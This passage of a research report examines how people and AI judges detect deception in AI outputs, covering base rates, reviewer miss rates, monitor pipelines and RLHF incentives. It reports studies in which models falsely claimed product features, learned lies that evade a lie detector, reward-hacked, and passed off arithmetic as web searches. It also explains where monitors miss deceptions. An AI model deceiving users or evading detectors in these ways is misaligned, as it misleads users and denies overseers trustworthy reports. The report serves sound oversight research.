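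*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes what can go wrong when nobody knows L. The paper studies an AI agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch. By the rule of three, the check would flag at most 3% of such conversations. But when people read the same 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 separate defects. Most were not deception, but the statistical problem is the same.

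In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. No correction could recover the true defect rate from the check's results. With a flag rate of zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that flags nothing provides no information about the true rate unless people also review some of the conversations.

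### Rare does not mean harmless

All these calculations give every deception equal weight. A deception that occurs once in 100,000 outputs may matter more than all the others combined, so a low base rate is not enough to show that a system is safe.

Suppose that 2,000 of a million outputs are deceptive. Of these, 1,990 are minor and cost their readers $1 each, while 10 are false reports about financial software and cost $10,000 each. The false reports make up 0.5% of the deceptions but cause 98% of the harm ($100,000 of $101,990).

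At 50 cents per output, checking all one million would cost $500,000, far more than the deceptions do. But if the serious cases all occur among 10,000 outputs about financial software, checking only those would cost $5,000 and prevent $100,000 in harm. Checking every one of them is clearly worthwhile, even though the base rate of serious deception among them is only 0.1%.

A monitor's catch rate also depends on whether deceptions are weighted by harm. Suppose a monitor catches 84% of minor deceptions but only 20% of serious ones, perhaps because the serious ones are subtler. If serious deceptions are very rare but cause nearly all the harm, the monitor catches 84% of deceptions by count but only 21% when they are weighted by harm. This matters for OpenAI's monitor because its 84% combines types of deception that OpenAI describes as relatively minor with others that are more concerning, and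 OpenAI does not report separate figures for them.

The worst failures are also the hardest to count. If a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations cost $10 million, it would add an average of $1 million in harm per million conversations, about ten times the total in the example above. Yet a million replays like those Williams and colleagues ran would have a 90% chance of containing no such failure.

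This doesn't justify treating every output as a possible catastrophe. The estimate of expected harm depends on guesses about how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and for events nobody has observed, both guesses could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. False alarms can also do serious harm. The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening could damage national security by driving away valuable employees, and that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions. A company that blocked 390,000 honest outputs to stop 940 deceptive ones would also have to count the harm from losing the honest ones.

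## How rarity and suspicion change the judge

The average person's T of 0.61 and L of 0.47 come mostly from experiments in which half the messages were lies. The figures may be quite different for a developer who has read an agent's reports for a year and hardly ever found a deceptive one, or for a developer whose manager has just warned her that the agent makes things up. Psychologists have studied warnings in lie-detection experiments, but most of their evidence on rarity comes from studies of people searching for weapons in luggage or tumours in X-rays.

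### Rare targets are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published an experiment in 2005 that used an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of images contained one as when 50% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Rarity also seems to affect experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven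 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

The clinic and the laboratory had different base rates, but the readers in the laboratory also knew they were in a study. However, people should try harder when they think a real patient is involved, which would lower the clinic's miss rate rather than raise it.

Readers might miss more cancers because they want stronger evidence before reporting one, or because they have become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. False alarms help to separate these explanations, since a stricter threshold reduces both false alarms and correct detections. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably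 change. There was no sign that professionals were less affected than novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

In the mammography study, a stricter threshold explains only part of the difference in miss rates between the laboratory and the clinic. False alarms were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If only the threshold had changed, the miss rate in the clinic would have been about 17%, not 30%. With 50 cancers, the rest of the difference could be chance, or the readers could have searched less thoroughly. Wolfe and his colleagues distinguish how much evidence a person needs to call something a target from how long they look before giving up, and rarity may also shorten the search. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and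 colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to drifting attention.

A reviewer who stops reading a forty-page log at page three will miss a fabricated result on page thirty, however suspicious it would have looked.

Few of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used base rates below 1%. Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which analysed millions of searches for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, people spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common targets were different items, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to see. The result is still worrying for judging AI outputs, because each kind of deception is rarer than deception as a whole.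 Calculator hacking, for example, occurred in about 0.035% of GPT-5.4's replies.

Taking a majority vote among several people does not always reduce the errors that rarity causes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed experiments in which students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. A vote misses any cancerous cell that most of the voters miss, so voting helps only when most people are right.

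Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away private information, are closer to deceptive AI outputs, but the evidence conflicts on whether people miss more of them when they are rare. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. However, the study had only 30 participants, according to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), and those at the 1% rate saw only three attacks each, so luck could have had a large influence. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the finding with real emails at rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant difference in misses, threshold or discrimination.

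### When people widen a category instead

In 2018 Levari and colleagues reported almost the opposite effect. They showed people items one at a time from a continuous range, such as dots from purple to blue, and asked whether each belonged to a category, such as "blue". As blue dots became rarer, people started calling some purple dots blue. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. In this report's terms, the threshold loosened, so false alarms would rise as deception grew rarer.

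Feedback seems to determine which effect occurs. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which people narrowed the category when they were told whether their answers were right, and widened it when they were not told. People who get feedback keep hearing that "no" was correct, so they learn to say it more readily. Without feedback, someone who has said "no" a hundred times in a row may start to doubt that she remembers what a target looks like.

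People's thresholds loosen less reliably than they tighten. When people searched for road hazards or cancerous cells without feedback, their thresholds did not tighten, but they did not reliably loosen either.

A lack of feedback may also explain why judges in the tests of the Park-Levine model hardly adjusted to the mix of truths and lies. But people can learn a base rate without feedback. The students who sorted blood cells knew in advance what share were cancerous, and they missed about half of the rare cancerous cells even though nobody corrected them during the main task.

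### What reviewers of AI outputs should expect

A developer who approves an agent's reports gets lopsided feedback. Most reports are honest, so the software usually works and her approval seems right. She may soon learn from the log that she was wrong to accuse the agent of inventing a test run, but she may never find out that she accepted a subtle deception. This should make her require stronger evidence before she calls a report deceptive, as in the low-prevalence effect. What she is looking for is also fairly definite, because a test command either appears in the log or does not.

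Paid graders who label thousands of answers for "concealed uncertainty" are more likely to widen the category as clear cases disappear, because it has no precise boundary and they may get no feedback on their verdicts for weeks. An organisation could widen its categories in the same way. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI was counting needless requests for confirmation as deceptive, although it may have had other reasons for doing so.

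The low-prevalence effect is therefore the better guide to how the developer will judge outputs, and category widening is the better guide to how the grader will. No study described here has tested either prediction on people who review AI outputs for deception. Participants in the search experiments knew what they were looking for, but a user in the truth default is not looking for deception at all, so her miss rate could be much higher than any of these figures.

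The closest test used an AI reviewer instead of a person, and errors instead of deception. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had a model check short briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. Lijo attributes the whole difference to reduced effort. The result shows that an understated error rate can let errors through even when the reviewer has everything needed to find them, though it doesn't show how people would behave.

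### What suspicion does

Warnings, by contrast, make judges more willing to say "deceptive". In 2011 Kim and Levine replicated McCornack and Levine's 1990 experiment on warnings and considered two explanations for the lack of any overall gain in accuracy. One was that moderate suspicion is best, because trusting people miss lies and very suspicious people disbelieve everyone. The other was that gains on lies and losses on truths cancel out at any level of suspicion. Levine cites their results in support of the second.

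The below-chance results that Stel and colleagues reported in 2020 do not fit this pattern. Distrustful participants rated honest speakers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in the other. Trusting participants correctly rated the liars as more deceitful, by 1.07 standard deviations. The usual difference is about 0.4 standard deviations in the correct direction.

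Stel attributes the result to false beliefs about liars. Levine objects that even training people to watch for the wrong signs has not pushed their accuracy below chance. He attributes the result to an unusual set of speakers, and Stel's second study would count against this only if it used different speakers. Hundreds of earlier results also support Levine, so his explanation is more likely, although he has not shown that these speakers were unusual.

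The two sides agree that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest messages. When deception is rare, this matters more than a change in how well they detect lies, because nearly all the messages are honest.

Suppose a warning lowers the average person's T from 0.61 to 0.49 and raises their L from 0.47 to 0.59. Their accuracy on an even mix of honest and deceptive messages stays at 54%. In a million outputs of which 0.2% are deceptive, they would catch 240 more deceptive outputs (1,180 instead of 940) but wrongly flag about 120,000 more honest ones (about 509,000 instead of 389,000).

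The warning raised the catch rate and the false-alarm rate by the same 12 percentage points, so one in 500 of the extra outputs the judge flags is deceptive, which is exactly the base rate. A manager would do just as well to leave the judge unwarned and pick another 120,000 outputs at random. The warning is also stronger than those in Levine's experiments, because this judge calls only 45% of a set split evenly between honest and deceptive outputs honest, while Levine's suspicious participants remained truth-biased.

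### Measures that mainly move the threshold

A stated base rate can make people more suspicious if it is higher than they expected, or reassure them if it is lower. The blood-cell experiments and Lijo's reviewer suggest that reassurance may be the greater danger for anyone who reviews AI outputs. If a team announces that only one report in 500 is deceptive, it should expect its reviewers to look less carefully, even if the figure is correct.

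Seeded cases are known examples of what reviewers are looking for, which an organisation mixes into real work. The reviewer is usually told afterwards whether she caught them. Many countries require a form of this at airports, where software inserts images of fictitious weapons into scans of travellers' bags. When targets are rare, reviewers require more evidence before flagging one. Seeding should reduce this effect because it makes targets seem more common than they are.

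Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slowing responses and having people work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback increased detection. They also raised false alarms, as a looser threshold for reporting a target would.

Epping and colleagues tested seeding in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, where people label medical images for rewards. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Of the known images that came with feedback, 20% showed them in some groups and 50% in others. People in the 50% groups missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. Epping and colleagues could then use the known images to work out how far people's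 probabilities were too low, and correct their probabilities for the unlabelled images by formula. An organisation can therefore adjust a threshold after its reviewers have given their verdicts, without making them more suspicious.

Seeding may affect where people look first, as well as moving the threshold. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls and scattered 50 known targets among 250 real trials. The students found more of the real targets, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with eye tracking, seeding raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked first at shapes like the ones that had appeared most often in the seeded trials, but they did not look at more items.

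But when students searched for two letters and every seeded target was the same letter, they became no better at finding the other. A company that seeds its review queue with invented test runs may likewise teach its reviewers to search for test commands without making them better at noticing concealed uncertainty. To avoid this, the seeded cases would have to cover every kind of deception that matters, including kinds that nobody at the company has seen yet.

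A company can also use seeding to measure its reviewers. None of the radiologists in the mammography study reported recognising an inserted scan, and Evans and colleagues suggest using the method for routine audits. With 200 seeded deceptive reports, a company could estimate its reviewers' L to within about seven percentage points under their normal working conditions. That estimate would be better than any from an experiment with an even mix.

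### Measures that improve discrimination

In Park and colleagues' 2002 study, people discovered most everyday lies through evidence or confessions. Both are available for AI outputs, since the log provides evidence and an agent often concedes a false claim when a user challenges it.

Asking for a confession is risky, though. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which just questioning a speaker makes listeners believe the speaker more without making their judgments more accurate. A developer who asks "did you really run the tests?" and gets a confident "yes" may be worse off. Questions help when the answer gives the developer something to check, such as the exact command and the time it ran.

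Knowing facts about the situation also helps. In a 2010 study by Blair, Levine and Shaw, people were better at detecting lies about a crime when they knew details such as where it happened and what was stolen. A reviewer who knows that the full test suite takes ten minutes has the same kind of advantage over one who knows nothing about the project.

But Street notes that the information in Blair's study helped only when the researchers encouraged participants to pay attention to it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing patient messages drafted by AI caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. So a company that gives its reviewers the log should also tell them which claims to check against it.

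Suppose reviewers who look up the claims have a T of 0.99 and an L of 0.80. In the same million outputs, they would catch 1,600 deceptions, a third more than the warned judge, and raise about 10,000 false alarms, one-fiftieth as many. These values are invented, but shifting the average person's threshold could not produce anything like them.

Cheaper checks can achieve more than warnings, because they change whether looking is worthwhile. In Lijo's model, a worker should check for a defect only if its rate is above

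κ / (c − R),

where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, R is the time it takes to repair, and c is the cost of missing it. With Lijo's example of 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 lost if it gets through, the break-even rate is 0.85%. Looking for deception alone would not pay at a base rate of 0.2%. If a searchable log cut the five minutes to one, the break-even rate would fall to 0.17%, and a brief look would just be worth it.

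### A cheap screen before a human reviewer

Nobody can search a million logs by hand, so a company might have an automatic monitor screen every output and send only the flagged ones to people. Suppose the monitor catches 84% of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, the figures assumed earlier for OpenAI's GPT-5 monitor. The table shows the results for a million outputs after the monitor screens them and one of two human reviewers checks the flagged ones. One reviewer has the log and is assumed to have a T of 0.98 and an L of 0.90, while the other has only the report and performs like the average person.

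| Outputs | Deceptive | Honest | Share that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 2,000 | 998,000 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the screen | 1,680 | 9,980 | 14% |
| Flagged, then rejected by the reviewer with the log | 1,512 | 200 | 88% |
| Flagged, then rejected by the reviewer without the log | 790 | 3,892 | 17% |
| Passed by the screen | 320 | 988,020 | 0.03% |

The screen cuts the human workload by almost 99% and raises the base rate the reviewer sees from one in 500 to about one in seven. The higher base rate makes each of her accusations more likely to be right. Caruso and colleagues found that thresholds shift less when the base rate is closer to even, so the screen should also weaken the low-prevalence effect.

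The reviewer without the log loses much of this advantage. Of the outputs she stops, 17% are deceptive, compared with 14% of those the monitor flagged, and she lets through more than half of the deceptions the monitor caught. The company would do better to give her the log than to ask her to judge the report without it.

A bad screen would not help either reviewer much. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested AI judges on outputs with hidden intentions, such as attempts to manipulate the user. Even when the judge knew which kind of manipulation to look for, its precision was high only when such outputs were common, and dropped sharply when they made up just 5%. A reviewer using such a judge would still have to sort through many false alarms.

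If the two stages make their mistakes independently, the combined rates are

L = L₁ × L₂ and 1 − T = (1 − T₁) × (1 − T₂),

where 1 stands for the screen and 2 for the reviewer. Here L is 0.84 × 0.90, or about 0.76, and only about one honest output in 5,000 is wrongly rejected. In practice the mistakes will overlap. An honest report that looks bad enough to fool the monitor may fool the reviewer too, so real false alarms will probably be more common than this.

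Under the first formula, L also cannot exceed the screen's 0.84, however good the reviewer is, because she never sees the 320 deceptive outputs that the screen passed. These are unlikely to be a random sample of the 2,000. If the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, it will tend to consistently miss deceptions that left no trace there. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) makes the same point about a simulated system for finding errors in food-aid payments. Even an AI that flagged every error it could detect would leave the other errors uncorrected unless people also reviewed some of the unflagged cases.

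Reviewing unflagged cases is a slow way to find deception, because only about one in 3,100 is deceptive. A random sample of 1,000 has a 72% chance of containing none. Reviewers would also face what Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox", in which automation removes most of the attacks and people become worse at noticing the rest.

A company can estimate what the screen misses more cheaply by running known deceptions through it. The company has to repeat this test whenever it changes the model behind the screen. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that the share of violating content that AI labellers caught varied by more than ten percentage points between models. The test covers only the kinds of deception that somebody thought to include, so people still need to read some of the outputs that the screen passed.

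## What truth-biased raters reward in training

A rater who misses a deceptive report during training may teach the model to produce more of them, while a reviewer who misses one lets a single false message through.

### From approval to reward

Raters can't score every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would approve. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the main model more likely to write the kinds of answer that score highly. As Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses. If raters tend to believe confident claims, the reward model will score confident claims highly, even in answers no rater sees.

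Suppose that raters approve whatever they believe. They approve honest outputs at rate T and deceptive ones at rate 1 − L, so the advantage of honesty is

T − (1 − L) = T + L − 1.

Honesty's advantage in training is the rate at which a rater approves honest outputs minus the rate at which they approve deceptive ones. This difference also measures how well the rater discriminates between the two. For the average person it is 0.08, because they would approve 61% of honest outputs and 53% of deceptive ones. A rater who believes everything gives honesty no advantage, because they approve both kinds of output at the same rate.

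Even if raters approve honest answers only slightly more often than deceptive ones, a reward model trained on many thousands of ratings could learn to favour honesty. But a deceptive answer may differ from an honest one in other ways that raters like. If claiming success makes an answer look more complete, and this raises its chance of approval by more than eight percentage points, the average rater will reward the deception overall.

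### When a false "done" pays

The size of the penalty for a caught deception matters too. The derivation below relies on assumed payoffs and is not a finding about any real model.

Suppose an agent has failed at a task. If it falsely reports "done", it earns 1 when the rater believes it and loses c when the rater catches it. If it honestly reports "I failed", it earns 0.2. Assume that raters always believe an admission of failure, much as people almost always believed confessions in the experiments by Levine, Kim and Blair. The false report earns (1 − L) − cL on average, so it pays when

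(1 − L) − cL > 0.2, which means that c < (0.8 − L) / L.

With the average person's L of 0.47, training favors deception unless c is more than about 0.70. With an L of 0.05, that threshold rises to 15. The lower L is probably more realistic for a rater who is choosing the better answer and hasn't thought about honesty, since Clare's participants rarely thought about it before anyone asked.

If the penalty were very large, false alarms would punish agents that honestly report success. An agent that has finished the task earns T − c(1 − T) for saying so. If c is more than (T − 0.2) / (1 − T), the agent would do better to say that it had failed. The table shows both limits for three raters. The T of 0.96 for the unprompted rater is an assumption, and the last rater has the accuracy assumed earlier for reviewers who look up claims in the log.

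| Rater | T | L | A false "done" pays unless c is above | An honest "done" pays unless c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, asked about honesty | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Unprompted rater | 0.96 | 0.05 | 15 | 19 |
| Rater who checks the log | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0 | 79 |

Almost any penalty works with the log, but without it the developer has to choose a penalty within a narrow range, and would need to know T and L quite precisely to find that range. If T + L − 1 is zero, the two limits are equal and no penalty works, so a harsher penalty can't make up for raters who cannot tell honest reports from deceptive ones.

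### The base rate depends on the judge

The earlier calculations took π as given, but training can change it. Developers often add a cost, with strength β, for moving away from the original model's behaviour. If the model has two possible responses and training finds the best balance between reward and this cost, then

new odds of deception = old odds × e^(Δ/β),

where Δ is how much more the deceptive response earns than the honest one.

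Suppose the agent initially makes a false claim in one of every 500 failed tasks, c is 1 and β is 0.1. If raters catch 47% of false claims (L = 0.47), deception gets 0.14 less reward than honesty, and its rate falls to about one in 2,000 failed tasks. If they catch only 5% (L = 0.05), deception gets 0.70 more reward than honesty, and its rate rises to 69%.

Real training may stop well short of this balance. It can only reward behaviour that occurs, so rare deception increases slowly at first. But if the model makes a false claim on one in 500 failed tasks, 10,000 failed tasks would include about 20 false claims that training could reward.

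Raters in training have more reason to check for deception than the break-even rule in the last section suggests. Under that rule, checking at a base rate of 0.2% often isn't worth the time, but the rule counts only the harm done by the report being judged. Skipping the check also affects how often the next version of the model deceives, so a low base rate today does not justify lax judging in training. The same applies to users whose feedback goes into training, but not to a developer who approves a change in a private project that no AI company uses for training.

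### When raters lack the evidence

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes models better at convincing people or better at the task. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave paid evaluators three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

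Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute much of this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories so short that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories. When they reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little but still did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy.

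Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism makes the 2024 result poor evidence about ordinary training. The criticism is still compatible with the derivation, because a reward model that isn't given the story can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it can reward them only for sounding convincing. A rater who reads "all tests pass" without the log is in much the same position.

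*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later tested a model that did have the facts. The model, Llama-3-8b, acted as a shopping assistant that could see a table of each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied what the table showed about that feature for the cheapest product. They compared the model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

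| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the feature was there, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The false claims in the second row contradict the assistant's own records, so they fit this report's definition of deceptive outputs. Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers about the products to estimate what it believed. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, not confused about them.

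The result fits the derivation well, since a customer who can't see the features has almost no chance of catching a false claim before rating the conversation. But the model was small, and the researchers had built the scenarios so that the truth would often disappoint the customer. Training on satisfaction can therefore greatly increase deception, but the experiment didn't measure how much it does so in commercial models.

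### Training against a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports the closest thing to a direct test of the derivation. Cundy and Gleave simulated raters who prefer a lie to the truth unless an automatic detector catches it. The reward was 2 for an uncaught lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie. By the reasoning above, lying should have a lower expected reward than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

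In fact, when models learned from their own attempts, they lied in the great majority of their responses whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. A likely reason is that L, which the derivation treats as fixed, falls during training. The model learns to tell the lies that get the most reward, which are the ones the detector misses. In one of these models, nearly all the responses scored below the detector's threshold.

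If human raters work the same way, an L measured before training will overstate how well they deter deception. Wen and colleagues' study is weak evidence that they do, because its evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

Cundy and Gleave also found that models stayed mostly honest when a detector caught more than 90% of lies, or when training heavily penalized moving away from an honest original model. Models trained only on a fixed set of example answers, which gives them less chance to discover which lies work, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

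The follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found less undetected deception in larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of responses that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% in a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to 14% in one with 405 billion. Penalising every flagged response worked about as well as sending it to a careful reviewer, even when the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of the honest responses. This makes false alarms seem less harmful in training than the earlier arithmetic suggests. But the study did not measure how the training affected the model's other abilities.

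Both studies assumed that raters prefer lies they don't detect, and every comparison was between a truthful answer and a deceptive one. Their percentages therefore can't be compared with the rates for ordinary use. The studies do show that the same training method can produce an honest model or a deceptive one, depending on how good the judge is.

### Rewards that don't depend on belief

Developers can avoid raters' credulity by rewarding something that software can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* notes that preference training is becoming a smaller part of how developers refine their models because such checks have worked so well. This helps in training coding agents, since a confident report doesn't change whether the tests pass.

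However, if the reward depends only on whether the program works, a failed task earns nothing whether the agent admits the failure or hides it, so training favors neither. To encourage honest reports, the developer also has to compare the report with the log and reward an honest "I failed" more than a false "done".

Models can also exploit gaps in the checks used to train them. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that developers who train models by reinforcement learning on software tasks have begun to encounter reward hacking. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is a small example. They based the reward on the two simplest tests for each problem instead of on human ratings, and chose those tests to imitate how people check programs. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled evaluators far less often.

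Calculator hacking, in which a model passes off arithmetic as a web search, may have a similar origin. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, which implies that training favoured it in some way. If training rewarded the model for using the browser but didn't check what it used the browser for, it would produce this behaviour even if nobody believed a false claim. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in that series of releases.

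### Has deception grown in practice?

Published deception rates have not risen with each round of training, though they should have if raters' credulity were the main influence on these models. Flags for deception fell from o3 to GPT-5, and Williams and colleagues measured both increases and decreases between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

So developers can evidently limit deception, at least in the forms they measure. Approval may still create pressure to deceive despite these declines, because developers also train models to be honest, which may offset that pressure. The improvement also isn't steady. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions before releasing GPT-5.5, the new model was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

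A falling rate is also harder to interpret if training removes the deceptions that judges notice and leaves the ones they miss. In September 2026 OpenAI added a caution to its account of Astra's alignment tests that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". To tell whether a model has become more honest or only harder to catch, a developer needs evidence that was not used in training, such as logs or a detector reserved for this check.

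## When the judge is an AI model

The detector a developer holds back for such a check is usually an AI model, like most of the graders and monitors described so far. These AI judges learned from human-written text and may have picked up people's tendency to believe what they read.

### Truth bias in language models

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) reports nearly 1,000 verdicts from people and from chatbots that included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across several prompts, people judged 59% to 64% of the messages honest, while the AI models judged 67% to 99% honest. When not asked about honesty, GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deceit, much as Clare's participants seldom mentioned it.

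The prompt's wording strongly affected the models' judgments. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) lists GPT-3.5's results from that study for each prompt. When the prompt only asked whether the writer was lying, GPT-3.5 correctly judged 99.8% of the honest messages and 1% of the deceptive ones. When the prompt also gave the true share of lies, accuracy fell to 78% on honest messages and rose to 45% on deceptive ones. These figures give a d′ of about 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.6 for the second, so the extra information mostly moved GPT-3.5's threshold for calling a message a lie.

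Barkett and colleagues then tested eight newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using three similar prompts. They wanted to see whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, would be less biased toward calling reviews honest. Across three pairs of models, each pair from the same company, the reasoning models called 59% of reviews honest on average, compared with 71% for the other models.

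The paper's abstract adds that the reasoning models were still more truth-biased than people, but the paper's figures don't support this. The reasoning models called an average of 59% of reviews honest, which is at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people. Two of the three, OpenAI's o3 (54.5%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (44.8%), were below that range. The third, DeepSeek's R1, called 78.7% of reviews honest, far more than the 55.3% for V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Because the reasoning model was more truth-biased in one of the three pairs, the study is weak evidence that reasoning itself reduces truth bias.

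The results for o3 are better evidence that some models can tell fake reviews from real ones. When the prompt mentioned that a review might be deceptive, o3 correctly identified 74% of real reviews (T = 0.74) and 75% of fake ones (L = 0.75). Its discrimination (T + L − 1) was therefore 0.49, about six times the average person's 0.08.

But the genuine reviews came from real customers, while researchers had commissioned the fake ones, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to lying. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that such differences explain much of the reported success at detecting lies from text. They had people argue in writing for claims that the writers either did or did not believe, and kept everything else as similar as possible. Models that did well on other datasets scored close to chance on these arguments.

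### A judge that suspects nearly everyone

A truth-biased model can become lie-biased when the material changes. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran twelve studies in which gemini-1.5-flash judged recordings of people. When the speakers described their feelings about friends, the model called 71.7% of them honest and was right 57.7% of the time. When the speakers answered questions about whether they had cheated, it called more than three quarters of them liars.

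Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* that, in one of the studies, the model correctly judged 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Those figures give a d′ of 0.21, which means the model separated lies from truths about as well as the average person, whose d′ is 0.20. But it needed far less evidence than people do before calling someone a liar.

With these values, the accuracy equation becomes

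A = 0.195 + 0.663π.

The model would be right 53% of the time if half the speakers were lying, 26% if one in ten were, and just under 20% if one in 500 were. A lie-biased judge's accuracy can therefore look ordinary in a standard experiment even though it would be terrible in everyday conditions, where lies are rarer.

The published abstract gives an even lower figure of 15.9% for a realistic base rate. The line above never falls below 19.5%, so this figure can't come from the same study. It comes from a set of interviews on which people score above 70%. Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying* reports that these interviews averaged a little over two minutes and that the model's overall accuracy on them was about 42.7%.

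If the 42.7% is for an even mix and one interview in ten was deceptive in the realistic condition, the equation gives a T of about 0.09 and an L of about 0.76. The model would then have labelled about nine in ten honest speakers as liars. T + L − 1 would be about −0.15, so reversing the model's verdicts would have given better results. The true mix may have been different, but as long as fewer than a fifth of the speakers were lying, an accuracy of 15.9% means that the model labelled at least four in five honest speakers as liars.

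The switch from trust to suspicion fits Street's account of human judges better than it fits a fixed truth default, since people under interrogation have more reason to lie than people talking about their friends. But the model seems to have weighted the situation far too heavily. Telling it to act as an FBI analyst or a first-year student changed how often it judged statements true, but did not make it meaningfully more accurate.

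### How instructions set the bias

In August 2026, Markowitz and Levine tested how including a theory of deception in the prompt affects models' verdicts. For *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), they gave four models 700 statements from five published collections. The instructions summarised one of seven theories, and half of the runs also included six passages from that theory's literature, for a total of 39,200 verdicts.

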